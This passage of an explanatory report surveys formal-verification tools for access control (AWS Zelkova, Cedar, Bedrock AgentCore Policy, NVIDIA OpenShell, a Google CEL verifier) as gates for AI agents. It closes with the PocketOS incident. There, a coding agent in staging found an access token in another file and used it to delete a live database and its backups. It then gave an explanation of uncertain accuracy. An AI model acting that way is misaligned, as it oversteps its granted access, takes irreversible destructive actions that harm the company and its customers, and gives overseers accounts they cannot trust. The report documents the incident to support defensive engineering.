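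TCAS, the older system, has prevented many collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. A proof about advisories assumes that the pilot follows them, so it would not cover a case like Überlingen, where mediation was incomplete because pilots could also receive instructions from air traffic control.

### Asking who has access

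The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers control access to stored files and other resources with written policies. A policy can contain many statements that allow or deny requests, and one "deny" overrides any number of "allows", so people easily misjudge the combined effect. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Engineers can use it to check whether a policy ever admits the general public, or whether two policies allow different requests.

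Writing a specification for every policy was too much work for most customers. Amazon therefore built a service that uses Zelkova to list who has access, and customers decide whether the list is acceptable. Suppose a policy has three statements:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from company 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from company 1.

The service reports that access is open to network A, to company 2, and to company 1 through network B. The finding for company 2 is slightly too broad, because the policy denies company 2 access through network B. Amazon accepts this imprecision to keep the findings short.

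Such a list can reveal a rule that nobody thought to write. For the store's refund gate, the list might include "refunds to any gift card", and a manager could spot the mistake without having thought of gift cards beforehand.

Amazon went from about a thousand solver queries a day to a billion within five years. At that scale, even rare timeouts matter. If the solvers can't finish in time, the analysis follows the principle of fail-safe defaults and treats a storage folder as public, so a customer who has blocked public access may be unable to open their own files. When Amazon tested a new version of one solver, the new version timed out on some queries that the old one could answer. Engineers fixed the problem but still ran both versions.

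### Replacing a permission engine in use

Zelkova analyses policies, while a separate program called the authorization engine applies them to over a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years replacing the original Java engine with one written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The team proved that the new code matches a formal specification, and also proved 52 facts about the specification, for example that a deny always overrides an allow.

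The specification had to describe the old engine's behaviour exactly, because customers relied on that behaviour. To test this, the researchers ran the new engine in "shadow mode", processing live requests alongside the old one, and used software to compare the two decisions. Some disagreements came from details of the old engine that the specification had missed. The eighth and last version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days of traffic. Amazon switched to the new engine in 2024 without incident, and it makes decisions three times as fast as the old one.

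Even 10¹⁵ successful tests leave room for error. If n independent samples contain no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At a billion requests a second, this bound would still allow roughly one wrong decision every four days. Real requests are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The proof covers all possible requests, but it compares the code with the specification, not with the old engine. Amazon needed both kinds of evidence, and neither would detect a mistake that the old engine had always made and the specification copied.

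This is stronger field evidence than any available for AI agents, partly because the problem is easier. AWS creates the accounts, actions and files that its policies refer to, so there is little doubt about which file a request concerns. A gate for a customer-service agent, by contrast, may have to determine whether a customer agreed to a refund.

### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

AWS also developed Cedar, an open-source language for permissions inside other applications. Much like LEANGUARD, Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the language's designers kept it simple enough to translate exactly into logic. A solver can therefore prove that a rewritten set of policies allows the same requests as the original, or find a request on which they differ.

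LEANGUARD refuses a call when data are missing, whereas Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. If a Cedar policy forbidding second refunds causes an error, a broad permit policy could therefore allow one. Cedar's validator is meant to prevent this by checking policies against a schema in advance. If it accepts a policy and the data fit the schema, evaluating the policy will not cause a type error.

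Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe the checks on Cedar itself in *How We Built Cedar*. They wrote a model of the language in 1,673 lines of Lean and proved seven properties of it, including the validator's guarantee and the rule that a "forbid" always wins. Customers run a separate program of nearly 16,000 lines of Rust. Every day, software generates millions of random policies and requests and compares the Rust program's answers with the model's.

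The researchers could have deployed the Lean code, as the developers of LEANGUARD and Tether did. The Lean model was faster than the Rust code, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision compared with 10. But few programmers know Lean, and the C code its compiler produces is hard to debug.

Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator. One could make the validator run forever, and random testing had missed it because inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. Random testing found 21 other bugs, some in the Lean model, but missed one in the Rust code for "in", the operator that determines, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. The proofs could not detect this bug either, because they are about the model. The developers fixed all of these bugs, but a theorem about Cedar's model is clearly weaker evidence about the running program than a theorem about the program would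 be.

### Commercial checks on agents' permissions

Amazon applied this approach to AI agents with Policy, a feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Amazon released a preview on 2 December 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). The full release followed in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

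AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between an agent and its tools that refuses every call that no Cedar policy permits. The gateway also hides tools that the agent could never use under the current policies. Administrators can write rules in English, which a language model translates into Cedar. Software then checks that the rules refer to real tools and arguments, and a solver looks for logical errors. In one example, a policy never permits a refund because it requires the customer to be both a gold and a platinum member, which is impossible.

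The solver can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose a bulk discount applies to orders of 50 or more items, except for limited editions, and an administrator changes the exception to "limited editions in quantities over 200". This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition may look like a restriction. The analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive.

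These checks resemble the structural checks in NOMOS and, like them, can't find a missing rule. One of AWS's example policies permits refunds below $500 and doesn't restrict where the money goes, so it would allow a refund to gift card G. Cedar policies also keep no record of past requests, so limiting the total of several small refunds would require other software to supply the sum so far.

The gateway takes some facts from reliable sources. A customer's membership tier, for example, comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter. But the policies cover only calls that go through the gateway, so an agent with another route to the same service can avoid them.

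OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, covers more of those routes. It runs each agent in a sandbox and controls its access to files and networks at the operating-system level. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, these controls also apply to code the agent writes and any programs it starts. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests and, for some kinds of traffic, can let an agent read from a service but not change it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and tokens, and inserts them only into requests that pass its checks.

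OpenShell's "policy prover" checks whether an agent's permissions stay within limits set by the operator. If they don't, it gives an example of an action that exceeds the limits. The result applies only to the permissions in the prover's model. In April 2026, NVIDIA still called OpenShell "alpha software" intended for one developer working in one environment.

Google has a different use in mind for its verifier, which is to check policies that AI agents write. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), published in August, describes a tool for the Common Expression Language (CEL), in which engineers write short conditions for systems such as Kubernetes. Suppose a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an agent shortens it to

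is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443.

In CEL, "and" (&&) takes precedence over "or" (||), so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier, which uses Z3, reports port 443 outside production as a counterexample. If a possible violation depends on a function that the tool has no model of, the result is "Inconclusive". Engineers can also limit how deeply the tool examines nested data, so a successful check of such data may depend on that limit.

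The makers' pages describe what these products do but give no figures for how often they stop harmful calls or block legitimate ones in customers' systems. AWS says feedback from its checks significantly improves the policies its language model writes, but doesn't say by how much. For now, the benchmark experiments with research gates are a better source of numbers, although they tested different software.

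### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

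The press reports rest largely on the account of the founder, Jer Crane. Posting as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane blames failures at two vendors as well as the agent. The reports agree on the main events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, as Tom's Hardware reports.
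2. It ran into a problem with its credentials. Gizmochina adds that it then searched the company's code, found an access token in another file, and used the token to send a command to Railway.
3. The command deleted a storage volume that held the live database. The backups were on the same volume.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway's tokens had broad permissions across environments, so an agent working on the test system could change the live one. A single call to Railway's interface could also delete a volume and its backups without confirmation.

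The agent had safety rules, and when Crane asked for an explanation, it listed the ones it had broken, such as the rule against guessing. But these rules were instructions that the language model could fail to follow, and no enforced check stopped the call. The "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can produce a plausible but inaccurate explanation.

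It is less clear how much data PocketOS permanently lost. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a less established source, reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data.

### Which rule would have stopped the call

Several simple rules would have prevented the deletion or limited the damage.

| Rule | Effect in this case | What it depends on |
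|---|---|---|
| A task in staging may change only staging resources | Stops the call | A reliable record of which environment each volume belongs to |
| A person must approve the deletion of each volume | Stops the call unless someone approves it by mistake | An approval that the agent cannot supply itself |
| This token may not delete volumes | Stops the call | A provider that offers tokens with limited powers |
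| No single call may delete a volume and its backups | Leaves the backups intact | Backups stored separately |

The first rule fits in one line of Cedar, but the gate would have to look up in Railway which environment the volume belongs to. If it relied on the agent's description, it could repeat the agent's mistake of treating a live volume as part of staging. The second rule is the temporal formula that Kekatos and colleagues proposed.

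Where the check runs also matters. If the agent sent its request from a command line, a gate that covers only its official tools would not have received the request. A check in Railway's own interface would have covered every route. A sandbox like OpenShell's would have done the same if its policy allowed the agent to contact Railway only to read data. Keeping the real token outside the sandbox would also have prevented the agent from finding it.

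These rules are all too simple to need a proof. The case is good evidence for enforcing permissions outside the model, but it provides little evidence about whether formally verified gates are safer than ordinary ones. Formal analysis might still have helped earlier. If Railway had offered a tool like Amazon's, it could have listed everyone able to delete the production database, including the holder of that token.

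### Incident reports have no denominator

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary of the event and the reason for classing it as an incident. Estimating a failure rate would also require knowing how many times agents had done similar work without deleting anything.

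Suppose agents carry out N tasks, a serious failure occurs in a fraction p of them, and a fraction q of the failures become public. The expected number of public reports is then

N × p × q.

Fifty reports could come from 10 million tasks with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, if half of the failures become public. They could also come from a billion tasks with a failure rate of 1 in a million, if only 5% become public. Agents would fail a tenth as often in the second case, but the database would look the same. A rise in reports might mean that agents are failing more often, that people are using them more, or that journalists have become more interested. For the same reason, comparing the number of incidents with and without a particular gate is almost useless without data on how much the agents were used.

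Individual reports can still be useful. The PocketOS case shows that a frontier model can delete a live database during routine work, and that written instructions to the model don't reliably prevent it. Engineers can also check their own systems for the combination of permissions involved in that case.

Such a database almost never includes harm that a gate prevented. If Railway had refused the call, Crane would have had little reason to write about it. The gate's own log would record a refusal, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that the product logs every decision. But not every refusal prevents harm, since many of the calls LEANGUARD stopped on τ²-bench would have had no effect anyway.

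A company could get better figures by testing a gate in shadow mode, as Amazon did with its authorization engine. The gate would record which calls it would refuse, without blocking any, and people would review what those calls did. This would give the total number of calls, the share that caused harm, and the share that the gate would have refused wrongly. Harmful calls would go through during the test, so the test is suitable only for actions that the company can undo, or for a disposable copy of the system.
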